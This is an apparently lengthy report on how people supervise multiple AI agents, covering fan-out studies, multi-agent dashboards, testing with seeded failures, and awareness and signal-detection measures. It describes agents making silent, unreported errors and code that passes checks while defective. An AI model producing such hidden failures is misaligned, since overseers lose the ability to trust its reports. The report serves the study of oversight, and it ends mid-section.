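Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), had groups of eight people race to find targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers counted how many were active on average. People kept 1.5 robots going when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when they could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when they could plan a way around them. The last figure rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. Fan-out therefore depends on the particular person, machine and task, and a figure from one job is a poor guide to another.

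The researchers first measured neglect time by letting robots run alone, which overestimated it. In practice, users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or didn't trust it with a distant goal. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work by itself from how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the two times grows. In that study, the two most common older models both overestimated capacity.

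Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting directly. Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft on a military mission and changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Including waiting time cut the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision aid. Problems that participants had not noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue.

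The aid associated with the worst result was meant to prevent overload by highlighting busy periods in the schedule and recommending changes. Participants became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Even when the aircraft acted on their own unless a participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds, unnoticed problems reduced capacity by 36%. Only three people used each version of the aid, so the ranking is uncertain, but designers should take seriously the possibility that an aid meant to direct people's attention will distract them from the systems they oversee.

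An operator can oversee many more systems when commanding them in groups. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes, based on a US military field exercise. A commander wearing a virtual reality headset gave orders such as "survey this building", and software chose suitable robots nearby. An algorithm classed the commanders as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 workload estimates. The study covered only two commanders, both trained members of the team that built the system.

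*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) attributes the gain to spreading the interaction time for one command across many robots. If a three-minute command serves ten robots, each takes only 18 seconds of the operator's time, and the fan-out formula gives 41 robots instead of five. However, Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that group commands make it harder for the operator to observe and direct individual agents. If the refund overseer corrects a rule once for ten agents, she saves time, but a mistake in her correction also affects all ten.

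### Why the model fits AI agents poorly

The maze robots stopped when they got stuck, so anyone could see when their neglect time had ended. An agent that invents a ticket price keeps working, with no visible sign of the error. Suppose an agent asks for help once an hour but makes an unnoticed error every 12 minutes on average. If each interaction takes three minutes, the fan-out is 21 when calculated from its requests but only five when calculated from its errors. Learning the real neglect time requires checking samples of work that the agent reported as finished.

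Interaction time is also hard to estimate because it depends on how thoroughly the operator checks the work. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Even with the slowest agent and the fastest reader, a minute of writing takes three and a half minutes to read, which gives a fan-out of about 1.3. A developer who runs five such agents probably doesn't read most of their code.

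Agents with nearly the same overall accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. One reviewer could therefore cover about a third more work with the second system.

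Agents also depend on each other. If one agent interprets courier records for four refund agents, a mistake by that agent ends the neglect time of all five. Coding agents can overwrite each other's changes in a shared file. One developer told Long and colleagues that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have.

Requests that share a cause arrive together. If the courier's website goes down, five agents ask for help at once, and each answer takes three minutes, the last agent waits 12 minutes. The average wait is six minutes, well above the 3.7 in the table, which is for agents that get stuck independently.

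*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can review their actions. It warns that saturation can exist long before a failure reveals it, since reviewers may keep approving work after they have stopped examining it. An empty approval queue therefore doesn't show that the overseer is keeping up.

### Interfaces for several agents

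Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most commonly in three sessions. The developers watched for spinners that had stopped, kept notes on what they had asked each agent to do, and sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Errors and requests for clarification needed the quickest response, but the developers missed these most consistently.

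The team then built ParallelPilot, which runs alongside ordinary coding tools. Before work starts, it points out tasks that would change the same file and suggests doing them in sequence. During the work, a dashboard shows each task as a card, which turns yellow and blinks when an agent needs an answer. The developer can open a summary of the session or go straight to the agent's terminal.

Sixteen developers worked on two sets of six coding tasks, one with ParallelPilot and one without, and had 20 minutes for each:

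| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Developers who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.3 | 3.3 |

However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. They also did not have to review the code, so the study shows that they could keep more agents busy, but not that they could oversee more agents well.

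Other interfaces organise the display by goal so that the operator does not have to follow each agent. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a system that turns a trip request into goals for the flight, hotel and itinerary. The user can edit these goals before work begins, and software then checks the agents' results against conditions for each goal. If the outbound flight clashes with an evening show, the interface highlights both goals, suggests fixes and pauses only the affected work.

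OrchVis also calculates a satisfaction score for each goal by adding the share of hard constraints met to a weighted share of soft constraints met. This score can mislead, because a plan that breaks a hard constraint can outscore one that meets them all. With a weight of 0.5, a plan that meets three of four hard constraints and every soft one scores 1.25, while a plan that meets every hard constraint and no soft one scores 1.0. The system separately reports whether the goal has been achieved, and an interface should show that first. Zhou has not yet tested OrchVis with users.

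*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for coding agents that applies the same idea to work that lasts for weeks. Each project has one row with a progress bar, and colours mark blocked projects and pending decisions. A separate agent drafts a weighted checklist, and the working agents file a "receipt" for each result. If baseline tests make up 30% of a project and an agent reports that finished runs have risen from 17 to 23 out of 30, the bar advances by six percentage points. Estimates without a receipt appear in a lighter shade.

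The software accepts a receipt only if the linked files match their recorded digital fingerprints. This check detects later changes to a file, but not whether the result is correct. About 30 people in the developers' lab use the dashboard. In one workspace, ten of 36 projects were blocked or waiting for a decision, so more than a quarter of such a list may need a person's attention at once.

When a summary shows a problem, the operator still has to find out what happened. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) draws each agent at a desk in a cartoon office and offers several views of its work, including a timeline and a feed that separates reasoning from actions. In a test, eight people answered questions about finished runs, such as what files the agent had produced. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an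 existing dashboard. Part of the accuracy gap comes from one participant, who scored 50% with the existing dashboard.

AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a language model that checks an agent's work against the task and sends it back if something is missing. In a test with small models, each run 50 times, one check raised the task completion rate from 44% to 78% for the second-largest model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The scoring only tested whether the required files existed, so it could not detect errors inside them.

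| Interface | Test with people | Live supervision of several agents |
|---|---|---|
| ParallelPilot | 16 developers, short tasks | Tested, without code review |
| Project Progress Desk | Daily use in one lab | In use, with no controlled comparison |
| AgentGUI | 8 people reading finished runs | Not tested |
| OrchVis | None | Not tested |

### Choosing which agent to help first

An operator with a list of waiting agents must still decide which one to help first. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found in simulations that robots surveyed an area much faster when a scheduling rule ordered the operator's queue than when the operator helped robots in order of arrival.

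For AI agents, a designer could divide what each minute of delay costs by the minutes the operator needs to respond, and put the highest result first. Suppose three requests are waiting in the refund shop:

| Request, in order of arrival | Cost of delay per minute | Time to resolve | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated dispute over one coat | £1 | 10 min | 0.1 |
| Courier question blocking four agents | £2 | 2 min | 1 |
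| Agent possibly paying the wrong customers | £8 | 4 min | 2 |

Handling them in order of arrival costs £162 in delays, compared with £60 when they are handled by priority. If software pauses the suspect agent at once, so that its delay costs only £1 a minute, the best order costs £26. Designers should therefore add automatic pausing before trying to improve the order further.

The losses from delaying a request are estimates, and they rise as its deadline approaches, so the software has to keep reordering the queue. It should also raise the priority of requests as they age, so that minor ones don't wait forever, and group requests that have the same cause, as process plants do to prevent alarm floods. The overseer should also spend some time checking random samples of finished work, because some failures never generate a request.

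Escalation rules determine what happens when she is unavailable. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models many agents sharing one person who is only sometimes available. While an agent waits for an answer, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or search existing records and withdraw the question if it finds the answer there. In the shop, a claim still unanswered near its deadline could go to a second overseer, and the software could stop giving agents new claims when the average wait exceeds five minutes. Without such a limit, every new agent adds to the queue, and the overseer can shorten it only by checking less.

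## How are these interfaces tested with users?

Designers test these interfaces in stages, starting with methods that take an afternoon and ending with trials that take months. They do this because a rule that seems sensible, such as one for ordering the overseer's queue, can still fail when a busy person uses it.

| Stage of the design | Method | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch | Expert review | Does the design break a known principle? |
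| Mock-up | Wizard-of-Oz session | How would people use a feature that nobody has built yet? |
| Working prototype | Think-aloud session | Where do people get confused, and why? |
| Nearly finished | Simulator with scripted failures | Do people catch a particular failure? |
| Nearly finished, in two versions | Controlled comparison | Do people catch more failures with one version than the other? |
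| In service | Field trial | Do they still catch failures after weeks of ordinary work? |

### Reviews by experts

In an expert review, a few evaluators check an interface against a list of established principles. Because they don't need users, they can review an interface that is still a sketch. The best-known list for AI is the 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction that Saleema Amershi and colleagues published in 2019. These include making clear what the system can do and making it easy to correct. The guidelines were written mainly for bounded features such as search and recommendations.

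Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, drew 14 principles for agents from 106 papers published since 2019. One is that users should be able to override or adjust the agent at any point. Another is that consistency should take priority over accuracy, because people can learn to compensate for systematic errors but not for random ones. Three evaluators then spent about an hour and a half with each of nine products, first as new users and then as returning ones, and rated each product on every principle from -2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT averaged 1.14, Claude Code 0.43 and the companion app Character.ai -0.36.

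These scores are more useful as an example of the method than as a ranking of the products, because the team revised unclear principles after rating the agents. Some principles are also based on little evidence. For example, the one on sharing the work of repairing misunderstandings comes mainly from a single study of user preferences. An expert can see that a screen has a stop button, but researchers need to test it with users to learn whether an overseer will press it in time.

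### A hidden person in place of the AI

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, participants believe they are using a working system, but a hidden person produces its responses. Researchers prototyped an intelligent agent this way as early as 1993. A designer could test a new approval request for the refund agent by typing the agent's messages from the next room while a participant plays the overseer. If the first three participants misread the request, the designer can reword it before the fourth arrives.

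The hidden person has to follow a script, because a helpful human will understand questions that the real agent would get wrong. A person also can't settle 40 claims a minute, so the method is better for testing the wording of requests and the choice of controls than for measuring workload.

Participants can also build the mock-ups themselves, as in the co-design workshops on grading. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), 14 people designed agent interfaces with a prototyping tool while explaining their thinking. Only two had used an agent before, so most had to imagine the situation they were designing for.

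### Watching people use commercial agents

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking as they work. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) used this method in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* to study two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Manus shows a more detailed log of its work. The 31 participants were mostly frequent chatbot users, but none had used an agent. In a one-hour video call, each participant did two tasks, with 20 minutes for each. The researchers assigned the tasks from a set of three: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

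The researchers had chosen tasks they knew the agents could do, and participants generally completed them. They still ran into five kinds of trouble:

- They did not know what the agent could do or how much to tell it.
- The agent expected them to trust it with passwords and personal choices before it had earned that trust.
- It assumed that they wanted little involvement, though some wanted a lot.
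- It produced more text than they could take in.
- It often failed to recognise that it was stuck.

Several problems concerned intervention. Operator asked people to "take over" so that they could sign in to a slide-making website, and some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. One complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Others were afraid to send Manus a new instruction while it was working, in case they derailed it. Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise that anything had failed.

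Participants nevertheless liked the agents. On the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100 on which about 68 is average, mean scores ranged from 70 to 91 depending on the agent and task. A designer who relied on this questionnaire would have missed the frozen screens. The scores also don't establish which agent is better, because Manus scored 21 points higher than Operator for slides but 11 points lower for holidays, and each group had only 9 to 13 people.

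Thinking aloud also changes what people do. The interviewers periodically asked participants what they thought was happening and what they expected next, which is close to telling them to monitor the agent. People working alone might notice even fewer failures.

### Planting failures

Participants in the think-aloud study encountered errors by chance, so some saw none. Relying on chance works even less well for studying serious failures. If the refund agent makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 decisions, and each participant reviews 100 decisions in an hour, only about one participant in ten would see a serious mistake in that hour.

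Researchers therefore use seeded failures, which are errors they plant to see whether participants notice and correct them. Hazard analysis and records of past incidents are good sources of these errors. For the refund agent, examples include a customer whose bank has already returned her money, a photograph of the wrong door, and a log that lists a payment as held when it has gone out. A scripted simulator can present the same failure at the same point to everyone. Unlike a video recording, it can also respond when a participant pauses the agent.

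Before the first session, the researchers should define what counts as catching the failure, such as holding the payment before five o'clock. The screen must contain evidence that a careful overseer could find, or the test measures luck. The session also needs some odd-looking refunds that are correct, because otherwise an overseer who holds every unusual payment will get a perfect score.

Showing each participant only one failure gives the clearest result, because people who have caught one will start looking for more. Frequent failures also make people more watchful, so a test with a single planted error among many harmless actions, like Anthropic's test of permission prompts, is closer to real work.

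Several precautions help to keep participants from expecting the failure:

- The researchers describe the study as being about settling refunds. They can say truthfully that the agent sometimes makes mistakes, as a product's instructions would.
- Each session begins with a stretch of correct work, and the failure comes at a different point for different people.
- The staff in the room do not know when it will come, so they cannot give it away by leaning forward.
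- Nobody takes part twice, and pilot sessions use other people.

Withholding a study's purpose from participants is a mild form of deception, so an ethics board should approve it, and researchers should tell them the purpose at the end.

The debriefing should begin before that disclosure. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends neutral, open questions that start with the product as a whole and then turn to each error the observers saw. "What happened? How did that happen?" is better than "Why did you miss the second refund?", which tells the participant what she should have seen. Her answer helps the designer decide what to change:

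| Participant's explanation | What went wrong | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "I never saw the second payment" | Detection | Make it more prominent |
| "I thought it was for another order" | Diagnosis | Show the order number beside it |
| "I couldn't find how to hold it" | Action | Move or rename the control |
| "I knew it wasn't real money" | The test itself | Make the stakes more realistic and test again |

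Explanations given afterwards can be wrong, and some people never notice their error, so the interview adds to the observations but cannot replace them.

### How many participants

Suppose 40% of overseers catch a planted failure with the old screen, and the designer hopes that 60% will catch it with the new one. Each person sees one screen and one failure. The number needed in each group is approximately:

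*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04 = 94.2, so the study needs 95 people per group. If it relied on natural failures at the rate in the earlier example, it would need about 1,000 people per group for 95 of them to encounter one.

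| Detection rates to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 70% | 40 |
| 40% and 60% | 95 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 |
| 90% and 95% | 432 |

If a design raised the share of people who catch an error from 40% to 60%, a study with 12 people per group would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the improvement. Small studies that report no improvement in error detection are therefore weak evidence that a design doesn't work.

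Planting several failures per person reduces the number of participants needed, but not proportionally, because a careful person tends to catch most of the failures and a careless person few. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.3, a study needs about 45 people per group with four failures each, and about 35 with ten. Going from four failures to ten saves only about ten people per group and makes the purpose of the study much easier to guess.

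A study can also need fewer participants if everyone uses both screens. The researchers then have to vary which screen comes first and which failure appears on which screen, because otherwise an easy failure could make one design look better.

### Language models as test users

Recruiting 190 people for one comparison is expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to simulate users. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) describes earlier work in which simulated users detected usability improvements between versions of a website. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites a study in which simulated users with personal profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did, though only for mathematics tutoring and document writing.

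*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people. In 165 tasks from a widely used test of customer service agents, 451 people and 31 language models played airline and shop customers. The models were more cooperative than people, gave all their information at once, and tended to change course quietly after an agent's error instead of objecting. The agent succeeded more often with the models than with people. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so newer ones may not close the gap.

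Other studies found problems that an agent's score may not show. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were also a poorer substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated customer who provides a phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent can then pass without doing the part of the job being tested.

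None of these studies measured whether simulated users notice failures as often as people do. Zhou and colleagues compared reactions to errors, and GPT-5.1 came fairly close to people (88 against 94), but their measure covers things like emotional language and changes of strategy. A model also has no other work to do and doesn't get bored. Simulated users are useful for finding dead ends in an interface and checking that a scripted failure runs properly before the first participant arrives, but designers should not use them to estimate how many failures a human overseer will catch.

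### How nuclear and medical regulators do it

Makers of control rooms and medical devices have to show regulators that people can operate their products safely. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, sets out what it expects in its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). An applicant first selects a sample of operating conditions. It then checks that the interface provides everything the task analysis calls for, and that the design follows human factors guidelines. In the next step, integrated system validation, crews run whole scenarios on a simulator that closely copies the real control room. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues developed this method for the NRC in *Integrated System Validation* (1997).

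The scenarios must include failed displays, sudden jumps in workload, and situations designed to provoke errors. The NRC warns applicants not to favour scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or likely to end well. The people who run the validation must have had no part in the design. The crews should be made up of typical operators, not the applicant's best performers, and some crews should be of the minimum permitted size. The applicant has to set the pass marks beforehand and fix whatever caused a failure before the design is accepted.

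For medical devices, the international standard is IEC 62366-1, which regulators outside the US widely accept, according to Emergo by UL's *US HFRD Usability Testing* (2023). The FDA's guidance separates formative evaluation, which looks for problems during development, from validation of the final design. Participants may think aloud only in formative evaluation, because people don't narrate their actions in real use. Validation covers every task in which an error could cause serious harm, however rare the task is. Participants receive the training that real users would get, then wait an hour to several days before the test, since people forget. Observers also record close calls, in which someone makes an error but recovers in time.

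If participants make serious errors, the manufacturer has to show that its remedy works, not just promise better training or a fix in the next version. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, three participants testing an infusion pump start to flush the tube while it is still attached to the patient. Two others find the same screen confusing but avoid the error. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody makes the mistake.

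The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. It cites a 2003 experiment in which random samples of 15 people found 97% of a program's known usability problems on average, and never less than 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average, but only 55% in the worst case. These figures measure the share of problems found, and the FDA does not treat validation as a way to measure error rates. If all 15 overseers catch a planted failure, the true miss rate could be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence). To rule out a miss rate above 5% at the same confidence level, 59 overseers would all have to catch the failure.

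The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026, but Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, reports that the changes mainly affect definitions and documentation.

### What an AI developer could adopt

An AI developer could take over much of this without a regulator. The shop's supplier might do it as follows:

| Practice | Version for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Choose scenarios by hazard | Double refund, false log entry, courier outage with a full queue |
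| Use independent testers | Staff who did not design the screen run the sessions |
| Recruit typical operators | Evening-shift clerks, not the supplier's engineers |
| Set the pass mark first | All 59 overseers hold a duplicate £5,000 payment |
| Test the final version under normal conditions | No thinking aloud, and a few days after training |
| Fix and test again before release | New participants face the same failure |

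A design that depends on permission prompts would probably fail such a test, since few of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. The supplier would then know before release that the software itself has to block the payment.

Full validation of every feature would be too slow for most software companies. The NRC limits such work in its interim guidance for new reactor types, *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*. Its staff concentrate their reviews on the aspects of a plant that matter most for safety and where people are likely to have difficulty acting correctly. For the refund agent, that would mean concentrating on large payments and faulty rules that affect many customers, not on the wording of routine e-mails.

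Model updates are harder to fit into this scheme. In a presentation on FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff discussed software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm without changing the interface, it needs to submit only a short justification and summary of the human factors work, with no new validation test. This is reasonable for a tool with one narrow job, but it would be a mistake for an agent, because a new model can make different errors that the old screen does not reveal. The supplier could keep a library of scripted failures, add to it after each incident, and test the most serious ones with new participants whenever the model changes.

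### Trials in service

Even a realistic simulation lasts only hours, while habituation and loss of skill develop over weeks. A field trial can reveal these effects, but the FDA advises manufacturers to run simulated tests first, to find the worst problems before real users do. It also warns against relying on users' accounts of their own behaviour. The shop could begin its field trial with small refunds at one branch and have a second person check a random sample of the overseer's decisions.

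Testing with seeded failures can continue after the interface is in use. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine, and afterwards tell them which weapons were fictional. The shop could occasionally put a fake claim into the overseer's queue, with software that prevents it from ever being paid. She must not be able to recognise the fakes, and the shop should use the results to improve the screen. If it uses them to punish her, she may start holding every doubtful payment to protect herself.

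## Which measurements show whether oversight works?

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Serious harm is rare, so researchers often measure something easier to collect, such as the operator's knowledge, workload or trust in the system. These measures can help explain why an interface succeeds or fails, but an interface can score well on several of them while its users miss most of the system's failures.

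### What the operator knows

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation at a random moment, blank the screens, ask the operator questions, and compare the answers with the true state of the system. The questions cover all three levels of situation awareness. The refund overseer might have to say how many payments are on hold (perception), which order has been refunded too much (understanding), and which payments will leave before five o'clock (projection).

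*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compared 38 measurement tools and concluded that SAGAT is currently the best, if researchers follow its procedure. It recommends at least two or three freezes per session, three to six minutes apart, with none in the first three minutes. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. Researchers should also score the levels separately, since an overseer may see every payment on the screen without realising that two are for the same order.

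SAGAT is impractical in live work that cannot stop, and it relies on the operator remembering facts she could normally look up. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task continues and the screens stay visible. The researcher signals that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when she is ready. The researcher records whether her answer is right and how long it took. A slow answer suggests she had to search for it. But operators can put off a question until a busy moment has passed, so SPAM may miss the times when their awareness is worst.

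*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) covered 243 studies. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 94% of cases, compared with 64% for SPAM, and SPAM's questions were intrusive in 40% of the studies examined. The 94% figure includes only studies that used SAGAT as intended. Moens and colleagues give 85.5% for all studies that used SAGAT. They also point out that the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by one researcher, although those reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many teams.

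The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much easier to use. After the task, participants rate ten aspects of it from 1 to 7, and the researchers combine the ratings:

SART = *U* − (*D* − *S*)

*U* is understanding (such as the quality of the information), *D* is the demand on attention (such as the complexity of the situation), and *S* is the supply of attention (such as concentration). In one study, the averages were 13.5 for understanding, 13.9 for demand and 20.15 for supply, which gives a score of 13.5 − (13.9 − 20.15) = 19.75. SART's weakness is that people cannot take into account what they failed to notice, and concentrating hard on the wrong order raises an overseer's score.

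Someone who oversees an agent also needs to know what she has approved. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a test in which people submit work they did with AI, then answer short questions about it without the AI. An answer is marked right if it describes the work accurately, even if the work itself is wrong. This distinguishes people who made a bad decision from people who did not know what they were submitting. In earlier research it cites, about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test. After the refund overseer approves a batch, a designer could test her the same way by asking which customers it pays and why.

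### Workload, usability and trust

NASA-TLX, the most common workload questionnaire, has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the person thinks she did. Researchers average the six ratings, or give more weight to the scales the participant considers most important. A low score can mean that the interface makes oversight easier, or that the overseer approves everything without reading it.

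The System Usability Scale (SUS) measures how easy a system felt to use, so Operator could score well even though many users didn't notice when it froze. Users rate ten statements, alternately favourable and unfavourable, from 1 to 5. Researchers subtract 1 from each favourable rating, subtract each unfavourable rating from 5, add the results and multiply by 2.5 to get a score out of 100.

Trust questionnaires have a similar limit. One common version has 12 statements, such as "I can trust the system", which people rate from 1 to 7. High trust is desirable only if the system deserves it. People also do not always act on what they report, as with the pilots who shut down an engine after a false alert.

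Reliance rates measure how often people accept or reject an AI system's outputs. Researchers separate over-reliance (the share of wrong outputs an operator accepts) from under-reliance (the share of correct outputs she rejects), because the overall acceptance rate is not informative by itself. An operator who accepts everything has an over-reliance rate of 100%, even if the agent is rarely wrong.

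### How far the measures agree

In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues compared three measures of awareness on the same people. Twenty students marked buildings, routes and hostile areas on a map as reports came in from simulated field agents. The researchers paused the task to ask SAGAT questions, then gave participants the SART questionnaire and a Critical Decision Method interview afterwards. The three sets of scores did not correlate with each other, and only the SAGAT scores correlated with map accuracy. A sample of 20 could easily miss a moderate correlation, but larger reviews have found similar results. Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and either SAGAT or SPAM.

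SART may partly measure confidence and workload, since it correlates with both. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), a study of remote assistance for automated vehicles, SART scores fell when participants had an extra mental task but did not differ between the main tasks. The drop could reflect a real loss of awareness, or participants may have rated themselves lower because they felt busy. In *Will You Be Aware?* (2025), a study of 30 augmented reality users, SART scores correlated at only 0.26 with the researchers' classification of each person's awareness.

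Workload scores cannot replace measures of awareness either. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that the awareness of people controlling uncrewed vehicles fell by about 20% as their workload rose. But for half the participants, awareness correlated with only one of the two workload measures, and for another 30% it correlated with neither.

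Even good measures of awareness predict performance weakly. Bakdash and colleagues combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, so awareness accounts for about 7% (0.26²) of the variation in performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the relationship as moderate. Endsley's reviews are more favourable, but *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* argues that her method overstates the relationship by selecting statistically significant results. Awareness scores can therefore help designers find out why people miss a failure, but a higher score doesn't prove that people will miss fewer.

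### Separating good judgement from suspicion

A detection rate is closer to what matters, but it can mislead too, because an overseer who stops every payment catches every wrong one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, points out that an accuracy score cannot show whether a judge has become better at seeing errors or just more suspicious.

Signal detection theory measures the two separately. It needs the hit rate *H*, which is the share of failures the operator flags, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of sound outputs she flags by mistake:

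*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the operator tells failures from sound outputs, and is zero if she flags both equally often. The criterion, *c*, is higher the more evidence she needs before she flags an output.

Suppose an overseer flags 40% of failures and 10% of sound outputs. Since *z*(0.40) is −0.25 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, her sensitivity is about 1.03 and her criterion is 0.77. With a new screen, she flags 78% of failures but also 40% of sound outputs. Her sensitivity is still about 1.03, so she detects more failures only because her criterion has fallen to −0.26.

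The next table applies this to 1,000 refunds, 50 of which are wrong. Each wrong payment the overseer misses costs £80. Stopping a valid payment costs £20 if she refuses it, or £2 if she only delays it while she checks.

| Overseer | Wrong payments stopped | Valid payments stopped | *d*′ | Total loss at £20 per needless stop | Total loss at £2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | £4,000 | £4,000 |
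| With the old screen | 20 | 95 | 1.03 | £4,300 | £2,590 |
| More suspicious | 39 | 380 | 1.03 | £8,480 | £1,640 |
| Better at telling them apart | 39 | 95 | 2.05 | £2,780 | £1,070 |

If needless stops are expensive, the shop would lose less money with no overseer than with the original one. If they are cheap, it is better off with a suspicious overseer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the rule for the best criterion. If correct decisions have no value beyond the costs they avoid, the operator should flag an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a failure as from a sound output:

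β = (share of sound outputs / share of failures) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In the shop, β is 19 × 20 / 80 = 4.75 when a needless stop costs £20, and 0.475 when it costs £2.

In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, expressing doubt based on the model's uncertainty led participants to reject more of the wrong moves, but also many more of the right ones. Judged by detection alone, this helped, but *d*′ calculated from the group averages fell from 0.63 to 0.25.

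The calculation needs an adjustment when a study has few failures. If someone catches all four planted failures, her hit rate is 100% and *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds half to the number of hits and one to the number of failures, which gives 4.5 / 5, or 90%. The false alarm rate is corrected the same way.

An interface can also shift the criterion without changing accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present, and those who knew more about the task were just as affected.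 People who explored the evidence kept about the same criterion as those without help, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Word puzzles are very different from professional oversight, so the size of the shift may not carry over to other work.

### What people believe, do and achieve

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake and colleagues, October 2026) collected nearly every kind of measurement in one study. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first solution was correct for one task, had a silent defect for another and failed visibly for the third, in an order that varied between participants. Code with a silent defect passed the automatic checks, which the researchers had told participants covered only basic functions.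 Code with a visible failure did not pass, and a comment explained the problem.

In one task, the agent had to add up gym members' charges and refunds. The silent defect made the program ignore refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight, and the results for silent defects were very different for each:

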